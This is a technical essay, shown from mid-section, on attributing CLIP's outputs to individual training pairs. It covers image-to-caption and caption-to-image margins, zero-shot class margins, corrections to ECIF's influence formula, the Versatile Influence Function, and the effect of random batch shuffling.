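| Plain cosine | $u_1\cdot v_1$ | 0.20 | Why are this image and caption close together? |
| Caption difference | $S_{11}-S_{12}$ | 1 | Why "dog on a beach" and not "dog on grass"? |
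| Zero-shot class margin | $z_y - \log\sum_{c\neq y}e^{z_c}$ | depends on the prompts | Why this class, out of this list? |

In the last row, $z_c$ is the image's similarity to the text prompt for class $c$, and $y$ is the correct class.

### Image to caption and caption to image

The match's similarity is the same in both margins, so the gap between them comes entirely from the negatives:

$$f_2 - f_1 = \log(e^{S_{12}}+e^{S_{13}}) - \log(e^{S_{21}}+e^{S_{31}}) = 3.049 - 2.127 = 0.922$$

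The beach photo's strongest competing caption has a similarity of 3, while the beach caption's strongest competing image has a similarity of 2. Picking the right photo for the caption is therefore easier than picking the right caption for the photo.

For $f_1$ the image stays fixed and the captions vary, so the negatives come from the text encoder. For $f_2$ they come from the image encoder. Both encoders still receive gradient in either direction, as the derivatives with respect to each embedding show (divided by the logit scale):

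| Embedding | Gradient of $f_1$ | Gradient of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| beach photo, $u_1$ | $v_1 - 0.953\,v_2 - 0.047\,v_3$ | $v_1$ |
| grass photo, $u_2$ | 0 | $-0.881\,v_1$ |
| bus photo, $u_3$ | 0 | $-0.119\,v_1$ |
| "dog on a beach", $v_1$ | $u_1$ | $u_1 - 0.881\,u_2 - 0.119\,u_3$ |
| "dog on grass", $v_2$ | $-0.953\,u_1$ | 0 |
| "red bus", $v_3$ | $-0.047\,u_1$ | 0 |

$f_1$ does not depend on the grass photo's embedding, and $f_2$ does not depend on the grass caption's embedding. A training pair that mostly changes how the model encodes the word "grass" should therefore affect $f_1$ more than $f_2$. The two rankings of training pairs will still overlap, because all images share one encoder and all captions share another.

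CLIP's errors also differ by direction. *RePair* (2026) sorts CLIP's retrieval failures on MS COCO photographs by type. Wrong attributes, such as colours, appear in 33.7% of the wrong captions that CLIP retrieves for an image, but in 10.7% of the wrong images that it retrieves for a caption. The paper attributes this to the fact that a wrong caption can mention details that aren't in the photo, whereas a wrong image is a real photograph with no invented details. Wrong objects are about equally common in both directions (44.0% and 48.3%).

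Scoring the directions separately takes little extra compute and loses no information. TRAK's scores are linear in the query gradient, so before TRAK shrinks small scores to zero, a training pair's score for $f_1+f_2$ is exactly its score for $f_1$ plus its score for $f_2$. In an example from Park and colleagues, the target was a photo of giraffes with a caption that doesn't mention giraffes. The most helpful training pairs had captions containing "a couple of animals", often with no giraffe in the image. Separate scores would show whether these pairs helped the model choose the caption, the photo or both.

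### Plain cosine

The cosine similarity of a pair includes no negatives and its gradient involves only $u_1$ and $v_1$, so a training pair that only pushes competitors away gets a score of zero. Suppose training pair A lowers the beach photo's similarity to "dog on grass" by 1 and changes nothing else, while training pair B raises the photo's similarity to all three captions by 1.

| | Change in cosine | Change in $f_1$ | Change in $f_2$ |
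|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.92 | 0 |
| B | +0.05 | 0 | +1.00 |

B moves the photo closer to every caption, which helps it outscore the other photos but doesn't help the model choose between captions. Real training pairs usually do some of both, so cosine and margin rankings probably differ less than they do in this example.

Plain cosine similarity is the right output when the application uses the cosine itself, for instance to discard image-text pairs from the web that score below a fixed threshold, but it is a poor substitute for a margin when the application compares candidates.

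Park and colleagues compute scores for the summed margins, but test them by removing the top-ranked pairs, retraining and recording the drop in the target's cosine. Removing 400 pairs, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the cosine by 0.36 on average over 100 targets, compared with 0.11 for removing the target's nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. They describe an association as learned when its cosine is high relative to other pairs, but the cosine can also drop because the photo has moved away from all captions. The association probably did weaken, given a drop as large as 0.36, but recording the margins of the same retrained models would have shown whether it did.

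*Dissecting Representation Misalignment* uses the negative logarithm of the cosine as one of its query outputs for finding mislabelled pairs. This gives the same ranking as the cosine for a single pair, apart from the sign, but not when averaged over several pairs, because the logarithm divides each pair's gradient by its cosine. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 therefore counts three times as much as one with a cosine of 0.3. The logarithm is also undefined when the cosine is zero or negative, which could easily happen for a badly mismatched pair.

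### Differences between two captions

Subtracting one caption's similarity from another's gives a margin with a single negative. This margin equals the model's log-odds between the two captions, whatever else is in the batch. Adding the same amount to both similarities leaves the margin unchanged.

An image-to-caption margin is closely related to these differences, since its gradient is their weighted average:

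$$\nabla f_1 = 0.953\,\nabla(S_{11}-S_{12}) + 0.047\,\nabla(S_{11}-S_{13})$$

A training pair's score for $f_1$ therefore splits into a part about grass and a part about buses. A pair that helps only with the bus would need about 20 times the effect of one that helps only with the grass to get the same total score.

The alternative caption should differ from the original only in the property being studied. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP models on captions with a changed object, colour or number. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model gave the original caption the higher score 95% of the time for objects, 83% for colours and 66% for numbers. To study where the model learned to count, $f$ could be the image's similarity to "two dogs" minus its similarity to "three dogs". A margin against random captions would mostly reflect whether the model recognises dogs.

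When CLIP picks the wrong caption, a useful output to attribute is the wrong caption's similarity minus the right caption's. Training pairs with positive scores then support the mistake, and those with negative scores work against it.

### Zero-shot class margins

Zero-shot classification uses CLIP as a classifier without further training. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the prompt most similar to the image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes this as logistic regression on the image embedding, with weights that the text encoder generates from the prompts. TRAK's usual margin for classifiers therefore applies directly and doesn't depend on any batch. This output is convenient for an LDS test because every retrained model can encode the same prompts.

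The margin has to include the logit scale. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) computes class scores as unscaled products of image and prompt embeddings, which is enough to find the top class but not to compute a probability. Classifiers usually encode the prompts once and store the embeddings. If the attribution code treats these embeddings as constants, the text encoder receives no gradient. The attribution scores then miss every training pair that changed how the model encodes the word "dog" but not how it encodes dog photos.

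Changing the list of classes changes the output. According to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a yellow eggplant can drift towards "lemon" in CLIP's predictions. Suppose such a photo has similarities of 5 to the eggplant prompt, 6 to the lemon prompt and 2 to the apple prompt:

| Class list | Margin for eggplant | Weight on lemon | Weight on apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| eggplant, lemon, apple | −1.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
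| eggplant, apple | 3.00 | none | 1 |

When the list of classes includes lemon, the attribution almost entirely reflects how the model tells eggplants from lemons, and training photos of lemons could rank near the top. If lemon is removed, the model classifies the photo correctly, and those training photos have little effect on the margin.

Prompt wording also affects CLIP's predictions. *CHiLS* (2023) notes that CLIP classifies much better with caption-like prompts than with bare class names. On the fruit photos in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, prompts that describe visual attributes raised the same CLIP model's accuracy from 81.0% to 85.6%, and from 51.3% to 55.1% on fruit in unusual colours. Wording can also change the kind of mistake. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) uses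 a language model to write prompts to make errors less severe. The query should therefore use the exact prompts of the classifier it explains. If the classifier averages several prompts per class, the output should average them the same way.

A user with no particular classifier in mind could check whether rewording the prompts changes the top-ranked training pairs. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) lists suitable changes for a similar check on image search: spelling errors, case changes, keyword-style queries and paraphrases.

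### The training side still needs the full loss

Any of these outputs can go into $\phi(z_q)$, but none of them describes what a training pair contributed to CLIP's loss. Using only the image-to-caption margin on the training side omits the caption-to-image half of each pair's loss gradient. For a photo with the vague caption "a dog" and matching probabilities $p_1 = 0.99$ (image-to-caption) and $p_2 = 0.20$ (caption-to-image), the weights $1-p$ on the two margins are 0.01 and 0.80, so the image-to-caption score would leave out almost all of the pair's contribution to training.

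Even a query about one direction depends on both directions of training. Suppose the query is the beach photo's image-to-caption margin. Its strongest negative is "dog on grass", whose similarity to the photo is $S_{12}$. The grass pair's loss pushes this similarity down with a weight of 0.265, but only through its caption-to-image half, where the beach photo is a wrong image for the grass caption. The image-to-caption half compares the grass photo with the three captions, so it doesn't contain $S_{12}$. Using $f_1$ on the training side as well, to match the query, would therefore omit the grass pair's most direct effect on the output.

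Plain cosine is even worse on the training side. A model trained only to raise the cosine of each match could get a perfect score by giving every image and caption the same embedding, which would leave it unable to tell them apart. *TraceGuard* (2026), on detecting poisoned training data, points out that image-text similarity measures how plausible a pair is, not its effect on training. Poisoned pairs can have normal similarities and still push the model towards the attacker's target.

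*Dissecting Representation Misalignment* correctly keeps the contrastive loss for the training pairs when it uses the logarithm of the cosine for the query. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which selects CLIP training data by differentiating through the training process, also puts its data weights into the full contrastive loss. It calls its simplified formula, with a separate loss for each example, slightly incorrect because the formula omits the cross terms.

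### Outputs in recent work

No published study seems to rank individual CLIP training pairs by their effect on a zero-shot class margin or a one-directional retrieval margin. The closest is the method for tracing mispredictions in *Dissecting Representation Misalignment*, which uses the full two-way batch loss of test images that a fine-tuned CLIP model misclassified as the output. The training images it finds resemble the test images in shape or texture. However, this loss compares each image only with the contents of its batch, so it doesn't capture the mistake if the wrongly predicted class isn't in the batch. The method also takes absolute values, so a pair that caused the error and a pair that reduced it can get the same score. The wrong class's similarity minus the right class's would be a better output for tracing these errors.

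*CHIPS* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses the full symmetric loss, averaged over validation data from the target domain, to select pairs for adapting CLIP to medicine. Training on the top-scoring 30% of pairs matched training on all of them across 17 medical benchmarks. This is good evidence that the full loss works for choosing data that is useful overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of output, because the scores also include weights for how learnable and how relevant each pair is.

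Most work on bias traces it only to whole datasets. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted bias better than any other upstream factor they examined. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) audits one such dataset for biases that carry over to models. Ghate and colleagues measured bias with embedding association tests, which measure how much closer one group's images or texts lie to one set of attributes than to another, and compare that gap with a second group's. The unstandardised score is a difference between two averaged caption differences. It is differentiable, so using it as $f$ would extend the analysis from datasets to individual pairs.

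How much the output matters in practice is easier to see from data selection. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares selection methods on zero-shot classification and on retrieval in both directions. These are some of its accuracies, in percent, with 30% of the data kept:

| Selection method | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Image to text, Flickr30K | Text to image, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.9 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
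| Highest CLIP similarity | 15.2 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| K-center (spreads its choices over the data) | 10.7 | 21.3 | 13.9 |

Selecting data by CLIP similarity beats random selection for classification but loses to it for retrieval, and K-center does the reverse. Random selection and five standard methods rank in exactly the same order in both retrieval directions. For data selection, the choice between a class margin and a retrieval margin therefore probably matters more than the direction of the retrieval margin. This may not hold for a single query such as pair 1, whose competitors can be much stronger in one direction than the other.

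## Influence functions that remove a pair from the whole batch loss

TRAK's scores leave out a pair's effect as a negative. For pair 1 of the three-pair batch, that effect accounts for half of the drop in the batch loss when the pair is deleted. Two methods include it. ECIF is designed for CLIP-style models, and the Versatile Influence Function works for any loss that can be recomputed with an example missing. The Versatile Influence Function is simpler and handles hard negatives better, and ECIF's published formula has an error in its negative term.

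### ECIF's two terms

Hu, Ren and colleagues propose ECIF (Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss) in *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024, revised January 2025; ICLR 2026). ECIF treats the two roles of pair $n$ separately.

The positive role is the pair's own loss, $\mathrm{Pos} = L_n$. Hu and colleagues give it an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the total loss, so that $\epsilon = -1$ cancels it. The usual derivation then gives the reweighting influence $-H^{-1}\nabla\mathrm{Pos}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the whole coupled loss plus a small regularisation term.

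For the negative role, Hu and colleagues introduce a factor $\zeta$ and add $\log\zeta$ to every entry in row $n$ and column $n$ of the similarity matrix. In the softmax of any other image $k$, this multiplies $e^{S_{kn}}$ by $\zeta$:

$$L_k(\zeta) = -S_{kk} + \log\Big(\sum_j e^{S_{kj}} + (\zeta-1)\,e^{S_{kn}}\Big)$$

Setting $\zeta = 1$ changes nothing. As $\zeta$ approaches 0, caption $n$ disappears from the denominator, as does image $n$ in the other captions' softmaxes. Pair $n$'s own two softmaxes stay the same because all their inputs shift by the same amount. The factor therefore weakens only the pair's role as a negative.

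Hu and colleagues then replace this curve with its tangent at $\zeta = 1$ and follow the tangent down to $\zeta = 0$. They call the resulting estimate of the negative role Neg. The estimated parameters after removal are

$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta + H^{-1}\nabla\mathrm{Pos} + H^{-1}\nabla\mathrm{Neg}$$

### The expansion gives a probability, not its reciprocal

Differentiating $L_k(\zeta)$ at $\zeta = 1$ gives

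$$\frac{dL_k}{d\zeta}\Big|_{\zeta=1} = \frac{e^{S_{kn}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}} = P_{kn}$$

which is the probability that image $k$ gives to caption $n$. The first-order negative role is therefore the sum of $P_{kn} + Q_{nk}$ over all other pairs $k$. The January 2025 version of *Dissecting Representation Misalignment* prints the fraction upside down, as $\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}/e^{S_{kn}}$. It does so in the main text, in the algorithm and in the appendix's derivation, so this isn't a slip in a single line.

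The running example shows how much the difference matters:

| Pair removed | Exact negative role | Sum of probabilities | Sum of reciprocals (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach | 0.469 | 0.418 | 125 |
| dog on grass | 0.469 | 0.418 | 125 |
| red bus | 0.059 | 0.058 | 277 |

The total loss of this batch is 1.011, so removing one pair can't lower it by 125. The printed formula also ranks the pairs in the wrong order. It gives the red bus the largest negative role because the bus is the easiest negative for the other two pairs. Even for the beach pair, 90% of the 125 comes from the two softmaxes of the bus pair.

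The formula for removing several pairs at once has the same problem. Removing both dog pairs takes two wrong captions out of the bus photo's softmax, but the corresponding printed term falls from 56.6 to 28.3, which would mean that removing more competitors has less effect.

Influence depends on the gradient, and the reciprocal also reverses the gradient's sign, since $\nabla(1/q) = -\nabla q/q^2$. Suppose the similarities were the parameters and the loss had curvature 1 in every direction. Removing pair 1 would then lower the similarity between the grass photo and its own caption by 0.376. The probability form predicts a drop of 0.293, and the printed form predicts a rise of 10.1.

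It is less clear whether the experiments used the probability or its reciprocal. At a logit scale of 100, a negative whose cosine is 0.1 below a dominant match has a probability of about 0.00005 and a reciprocal of about 22,000. Gradients that large should ruin a model when ECIF uses them to edit its parameters, but the edited models in the experiments keep their accuracy. The code may therefore compute the probability, although strong regularisation could also explain the preserved accuracy. The ICLR slides for *Dissecting Representation Misalignment* repeat the expansion at $\zeta=1$ without printing the result. A third-party summary of the ICLR version still shows the reciprocal, but this is only weak evidence about the paper itself. Anyone implementing ECIF should use the probability.

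### First-order removal and hard negatives

The corrected formula is still an approximation. For one softmax that gives probability $q$ to the removed pair, the exact drop in loss is

$$-\log(1-q) = q + \frac{q^2}{2} + \frac{q^3}{3} + \dots$$

and ECIF keeps only the first term. The gradients of the two versions point in the same direction but differ in size by a factor of $1-q$. Relative to the direction that separates the removed candidate from the remaining ones, the weights are:

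| $q$ | Exact drop in loss | First-order drop | Exact gradient weight, $q$ | First-order weight, $q(1-q)$ | Printed weight, $-(1-q)/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | −99 |
| 0.265 | 0.308 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.195 | −2.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −1.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.090 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 | 4.605 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | −0.010 |

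The first-order form works well enough for easy negatives, which make up most of a large batch. But its weight peaks at $q = 0.5$, so the hardest negatives, with $q$ near 1, count as little as the easiest, with $q$ near 0. Hu and colleagues designed ECIF partly because ordinary influence functions underestimate hard negatives, and the first-order expansion reintroduces some of that error.

The expansion also saves no work, because the formula for $L_k(\zeta)$ is exact for every positive $\zeta$ and finite at $\zeta = 0$, so one can compute the loss at $\zeta = 0$ and subtract. In the code, this only requires replacing $q$ with $-\log(1-q)$.

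Hu and colleagues prove a bound on ECIF's error for convex losses, but it leaves out the linearisation error because it compares the estimate with the minimum of the already linearised loss. One step of the proof also adds two inverse Hessians, although the difference between the two estimates requires subtracting them. As a result, the bound is never smaller than the size of ECIF's own predicted parameter change, so it can't show that the prediction is better than predicting no change.

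### The Versatile Influence Function

Deng and colleagues avoid the expansion by comparing two losses directly. They start from the definition of influence in robust statistics, which is older and more general than the version with a weight on each example's loss. It treats the trained parameters as a function $T$ of the data distribution $\mu$, and asks how they move when the distribution shifts slightly towards another one, $\nu$:

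$$\mathrm{IF} = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon\nu\big) - T(\mu)}{\varepsilon}$$

This definition does not require separate losses, so it also applies to coupled ones. If the parameters minimise a strictly convex loss, the influence equals $-H^{-1}$ times the rate at which the loss gradient changes along the same shift. However, each loss needs its own derivation of that rate, and losses in machine-learning libraries usually accept only whole examples, with no option to include a caption at partial weight.

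Deng and colleagues therefore take one finite step. Let $\mu$ put weight $1/n$ on each of $n$ examples, let $\nu$ put all its weight on example $i$, and set $\varepsilon = -1/(n-1)$. The weight of every other example rises to $1/(n-1)$ and the weight of example $i$ becomes zero, which gives the original dataset without example $i$. For an ordinary sum of losses, the finite step gives the same answer as the limit.

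To write this for any loss, they use their presence vector $b$ of ones and zeros. With $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones and $\mathbf 1_{-i}$ for the same vector with a zero in place $i$, the Versatile Influence Function is

$$\mathrm{VIF}(i) = -\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal L(\hat\theta,\mathbf 1)\Big]^{-1}\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal L(\hat\theta,\mathbf 1)-\mathcal L(\hat\theta,\mathbf 1_{-i})\big)$$

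Multiplying this by $-1/n$ gives the predicted parameter change on removal, in the form introduced earlier for CLIP's batch loss.

For one CLIP batch, the loss with a presence vector is

$$\mathcal L_B(\theta,b) = \sum_i b_i\Big[-2S_{ii} + \log\sum_j b_j e^{S_{ij}} + \log\sum_j b_j e^{S_{ji}}\Big]$$

Setting $b_n = 0$ lowers the loss by exactly the amount given by the earlier deletion formula, which is 0.938 for pair 1. The formula has one part for the pair's positive role and one for its negative role, so a user can still report the two separately, as ECIF does.

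The method still approximates how the parameters respond to removing the pair. It takes one step with the curvature of the full loss, although removing the pair also changes the curvature. TRAK makes the same simplification.

### A forerunner from survival analysis

Deng and colleagues check their method against a formula that Reid and Crépeau derived in 1985 for Cox regression, a standard model of how long patients survive. The Cox loss has the same form as one direction of CLIP's loss. Whenever a patient dies, the model computes a softmax over everyone still at risk, with the patient who died as the match and the others as the negatives.

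Reid and Crépeau's 1985 influence function has one term for a patient's own event and another for the patient's presence in other patients' risk sets. In CLIP's terms, the second is the gradient of a sum of probabilities $q$, plus a small term for the patient's own event. ECIF's expansion should give the same result. The split into positive and negative roles is therefore much older than CLIP, and the 1985 formula independently supports using the probability rather than the reciprocal.

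Deng and colleagues prove that the difference between their estimate and Reid and Crépeau's shrinks as $1/n$. In Cox regression with bounded features, each patient's share of a large risk set becomes tiny, so $q$ and $-\log(1-q)$ converge. This result doesn't carry over to CLIP, because the number of candidates depends on the batch size, not the dataset, and at a high logit scale a single hard negative can hold most of the probability in a batch of any size.

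### Scoring a whole batch at once

The removal gradient of each CLIP pair requires its own backward pass through the whole batch, as an exact margin gradient does. At CLIP's original batch size, this means 32,768 passes per batch.

There is a cheaper way if one has only a few queries. It follows from the formulas above and is a suggestion that still needs testing. First compute $s = H^{-1}\nabla f(z_q)$ for the query. Then use forward-mode differentiation, which modern libraries support, to find how fast each embedding changes as the parameters move along $s$. This gives the rate of change $\dot S_{ij}$ of every similarity. The predicted change in the query's output when pair $n$ is absent is

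$$\Delta f_n \approx \dot L_n + \sum_{k\neq n}\left[\frac{P_{kn}}{1-P_{kn}}\Big(\dot S_{kn}-\sum_j P_{kj}\dot S_{kj}\Big) + \frac{Q_{nk}}{1-Q_{nk}}\Big(\dot S_{nk}-\sum_i Q_{ik}\dot S_{ik}\Big)\right]$$

where $\dot L_n$ is the rate of change of the pair's own loss. As a check, suppose that moving along $s$ raises only the similarity between the beach photo and "dog on grass", at a rate of 1. For pair 1 the formula gives 0.265 from its own loss and 0.265 from its role as a negative, which add up to the 0.531 in the earlier table of gradients.

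One pass over the batch then scores all its pairs for that query. Because the encoders process each image and caption independently, the pass can run in small pieces that fit in memory. Only the matrix of $\dot S_{ij}$ has to cover the whole batch, and for 32,768 pairs it takes about 4.3 GB in single precision.

For many queries, TRAK's approach of storing one projected vector per training pair would work better. One could keep its Gram matrix and replace $(1-p_i)\phi_i$ with the negative of the projected removal gradient. This would bring back the compute-heavy backward passes, but only once per pair for each model. This combination is also untested.

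### How well the Versatile Influence Function matches retraining

Deng and colleagues tested their method on Cox regression, node embeddings (vectors for the members of a network) and learning to rank, but not on CLIP. In each case they removed one training object, retrained, and compared the actual change in the output with the predicted change. They also repeated all the retraining with different random seeds, which shows how much agreement is possible given the noise in training.

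| Task and dataset | Objects removed in turn | Correlation, prediction and retraining | Correlation, two retrainings | Retraining time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, METABRIC | 1,217 patients | 0.997 | 0.997 | 24 min | 2.4 s |
| Cox regression, SUPPORT | 5,677 patients | 0.943 | 0.955 | 225 min | 12.3 s |
| Node embeddings, Karate | 34 club members | 0.407 | 0.419 | 204 min | 109 min |
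| Ranking, Mediamill | 101 labels | 0.823 | 0.999 | 52 min | 2.6 min |
| Ranking, Delicious | 100 labels | 0.906 | 0.999 | 660 min | 2.8 min |

For Cox regression, the method predicts about as well as a second retraining. The two ranking results are weaker than Deng and colleagues' claim that the method matches retraining in all settings. Retraining has almost no noise there and scores 0.999, so the method's lower scores of 0.823 and 0.906 are due to its own errors.

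The Karate experiment is the most relevant to CLIP because it uses a contrastive loss with a softmax. The model learns from random walks through a social network and pulls together members who appear close to each other on a walk. Two retrainings correlate at only 0.419, so the method can hardly do better than its 0.407, but a correlation that low is not much help to someone who wants to know which member mattered. The speed-up is less than a factor of two, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the random walks and to code they could still optimise.

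The individual results for Karate make sense. For each of two pairs of members, the most influential member is a hub on the shortest path between the two, and those with the most negative influence probably draw the walks elsewhere. But the predicted sizes of the changes don't match the actual sizes well, so the scores are better for ranking than for forecasting how much an output will change.

All the models in the table are small, and most are linear. When Deng and colleagues replaced the linear Cox model with a two-layer network, the correlation with retraining fell from 0.997 to 0.238, about the same as the correlation of 0.219 between two retrainings. They ran out of memory when computing the Hessian explicitly for a model with 41,000 parameters. Two standard approximations that never store the Hessian worked with 82,000 parameters, taking 79 and 171 seconds. But a CLIP model with 150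 million parameters is about 1,800 times larger.

### ECIF's experiments on CLIP

Hu and colleagues did work with CLIP, though on small fine-tuning tasks. They took a pretrained ViT-B/16 model and fine-tuned it on labelled image collections with LoRA, which trains a few small matrices added to the original weights. In their main test they removed 10% of the training pairs and compared two models. One was fine-tuned again without those pairs, and the other was the original fine-tuned model after ECIF had edited its parameters. The figures are classification accuracies in percent, averaged over three seeds:

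| Pairs removed | Aircraft: retrained / edited | Food101: retrained / edited | Flowers102: retrained / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 23.07 / 22.77 | 84.93 / 84.87 | 68.16 / 68.53 |
| most valuable, by ECIF | 22.93 / 22.73 | 84.80 / 84.86 | 68.23 / 68.26 |
| most harmful, by ECIF | 23.50 / 23.02 | 84.83 / 84.90 | 68.00 / 68.30 |

The edited models closely match the retrained ones in accuracy, but this is a weak test of attribution. On Food101, retrained accuracy varies by only 0.13 points depending on whether the removed pairs were random, valuable or harmful, so an edit could come close to the right accuracy without correctly estimating the effect of any particular pair. Comparing the two models' outputs on individual queries would be a much stronger test.

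The table doesn't support Hu and colleagues' further claim that removing valuable data lowers accuracy significantly more than removing data at random. The differences are within the noise, and on Flowers102 the retrained model does slightly better without the "valuable" pairs than without the "harmful" ones.

Other experiments give better support. Removing up to 30% of the pairs that ECIF rated most valuable lowered accuracy on Food101 from 84.7% to 84.1%, while removing 30% at random raised it a little. Removing the most harmful 10% raised it by about one point. The largest effect was on ANIMAL-10N, a set of images of easily confused animals in which about 6% of the labels are wrong. With less than 40% of the data removed, models trained without ECIF's harmful pairs were over ten points more accurate than those trained after random removal. On Food101, ECIF was also clearly better at identifying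 harmful pairs than CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine similarity of image and caption.

The comparison with other attribution methods is hard to believe as it stands. According to the third-party summary of *Dissecting Representation Misalignment*, Hu and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that each method rated most harmful. This left Food101 accuracy at 77.3% for TRAK, 78.3% for a standard influence function and 78.4% for TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training checkpoints, compared with 84.9% for random removal. The summary attributes the gap to these methods ignoring the negative role, but a method that only missed this role should do about as well as random removal, not 7 points worse. A reversed sign in the baseline scores could explain the drop, because the experiment would then have removed the most useful pairs. If so, TRAK would be far better than ECIF at finding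 valuable data, since removing the pairs ECIF rated valuable left 84.8%. Different training settings could also explain the drop.

### Running time

The reported speed of ECIF varies between versions. The January 2025 table gives 291.8 for retraining on Food101 and 29.1 for ECIF, about a factor of ten. The column is labeled in seconds, but the text gives minutes and reports a saving of 40 to 50%, at most a factor of two. The slides for *Dissecting Representation Misalignment* give 875.4 and 436.8 seconds, also a factor of two. Their CIFAR-100 times are exactly 60 times those in the January table, so the January times were probably in minutes. A factor of two is the safer estimate of ECIF's speedup over retraining when removing one set of pairs.

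Editing the parameters once with ECIF takes half as long as retraining once, but this comparison understates ECIF's advantage for attribution. Scoring 10,000 pairs individually by retraining would take 10,000 runs, whereas an influence function reuses the same inverse Hessian for all of them.

### Mislabelled pairs and wrong predictions

To test whether ECIF finds mismatched pairs, Hu and colleagues gave 10 to 30% of the training images a wrong label and ranked all pairs by their estimated effect on a clean validation set. The 8 highest-ranked pairs were all mislabelled. With 20% wrong labels, 8 pairs chosen at random would all be mislabelled about 3 times in a million, so the ranking works for the top pairs. The test doesn't measure how many mislabelled images ECIF would miss further down the ranking. A fair comparison would also include ranking pairs by the model's own cosine similarity,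 which should easily catch a photo of a dog labelled "truck".

These experiments used batches of 16, and one of the datasets, CIFAR-10, has ten classes. If the captions are class names, every batch contains at least six repeated captions, so false negatives are common. In such batches $q$ is often around one half, and at that value the first-order form has half the exact gradient weight.

Hu and colleagues are inconsistent about the score's sign. In the main text, the score is the predicted change in validation loss when a pair is removed, so a harmful pair gets a negative score. The algorithm leaves out a minus sign, so harmful pairs get positive scores. They select mislabelled pairs by the "highest negative" score in one place and by the highest positive score in another.

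To trace wrong predictions, Hu and colleagues use a relative score, because they found that some pairs move the parameters so much that they rank high for almost any query. The relative score measures how much a pair could change the query's loss if the parameters could move only a fixed small distance. The user may reweight the pair's two roles freely, even in opposite directions. The largest possible change is proportional to the length of the query gradient's projection onto the plane spanned by the two influence vectors. The published formula divides the square of this length by the length of the query gradient, which gives the same ranking of training pairs for any one query.

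This score depends only on the direction in which a pair would shift the parameters. A pair with a tiny shift in exactly the right direction outranks one with a large shift 45 degrees away from that direction. The score can help find related images, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a pair. The only evidence for it is the visual resemblance mentioned earlier, which a nearest-neighbour search might well produce too.

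### Removing groups, and the fixed batch

The choice between the methods matters most for near-duplicates. Suppose two copies of a caption each take a probability of 0.45 in a photo's softmax. Removing either one lowers the photo's loss by 0.60, but removing both lowers it by 2.30, because no strong competitor remains. The corrected ECIF formula adds the probabilities and predicts a drop of 0.90. The Versatile Influence Function can set both entries of the presence vector to zero and get the exact drop. It can also handle replacement by subtracting the loss of a batch that contains the substitute.

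Both methods need an inverse Hessian, which is the main obstacle at CLIP's scale. Hu and colleagues reduce the computation with LoGra, which projects each layer's inputs and backpropagated gradients to a smaller size before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. Deng and colleagues suggest similar shortcuts for future work, including EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature with small matrices. *Influence Estimation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) already uses EK-FAC for encoders trained without labels, with its own label-free definition of influence. These methods make the curvature easier to compute without fixing which training-side gradient it multiplies, so a CLIP implementation could combine any of them with the exact removal gradient.

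Both methods require a choice about how to assign pairs to batches. ECIF's algorithm divides the training data into random batches once, and a pair acts as a negative only for other pairs in its batch. If the beach photo and the grass photo land in different batches, neither directly affects the other's loss, and a second random division could give quite different scores. The Versatile Influence Function leaves the choice to whoever defines the loss, which could be an average over many random batches. CLIP draws new batches in every epoch, which makes its loss random. Deng and colleagues report that their formula still gives meaningful results when the loss is random, but the Karate experiment is their only test of this with a contrastive loss.

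## Batches that change during training

Because CLIP reshuffles its batches every epoch, it is partly a matter of chance which pairs act as negatives for each other. Suppose a training set has 80,000 pairs and training uses batches of 600. The chance that the beach pair and the grass pair share a batch in a given epoch is 599/79,999, or about 0.75%. The chance that they meet at least once in 100 epochs is

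$$1-(1-0.0075)^{100} \approx 53\%$$

Two training runs that differ only in their shuffling can therefore differ in whether the beach pair was ever a negative for the grass pair. The two pairs never share a batch in 47% of runs, share one batch in 36%, and share more than one in 17%. With CLIP's original 400 million pairs and batches of 32,768, the chance that two given pairs share a batch in an epoch is 0.008%.

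A pair's effect on a group of similar pairs is much more stable. If the dataset contains 100 pairs that show dogs on grass, the beach pair shares a batch with one of them about 75 times over 100 epochs, give or take 9. Scores based on a pair's effect on a whole topic should therefore be similar in every run, whereas those based on its direct effect on one other pair are mostly due to chance.

Retraining on a subset also changes how often two pairs share a batch. An LDS test that keeps half of the data raises the chance per epoch from 0.75% to 1.5%, so any two remaining pairs affect each other about twice as often as in the original run.

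### The expected batch loss

An attribution that doesn't depend on one particular shuffle can use the training-side target from the discussion of negatives, a pair's average loss over random batches of the original size. For a dataset of $M$ pairs and a batch size of $N$, adding up these averages gives the expected loss over one epoch:

$$\bar L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_A\big[L_i(\theta;A)\big]$$

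where $L_i(\theta;A)$ is the two-way loss of pair $i$ and $A$ is a random set of $N-1$ other pairs that share its batch.

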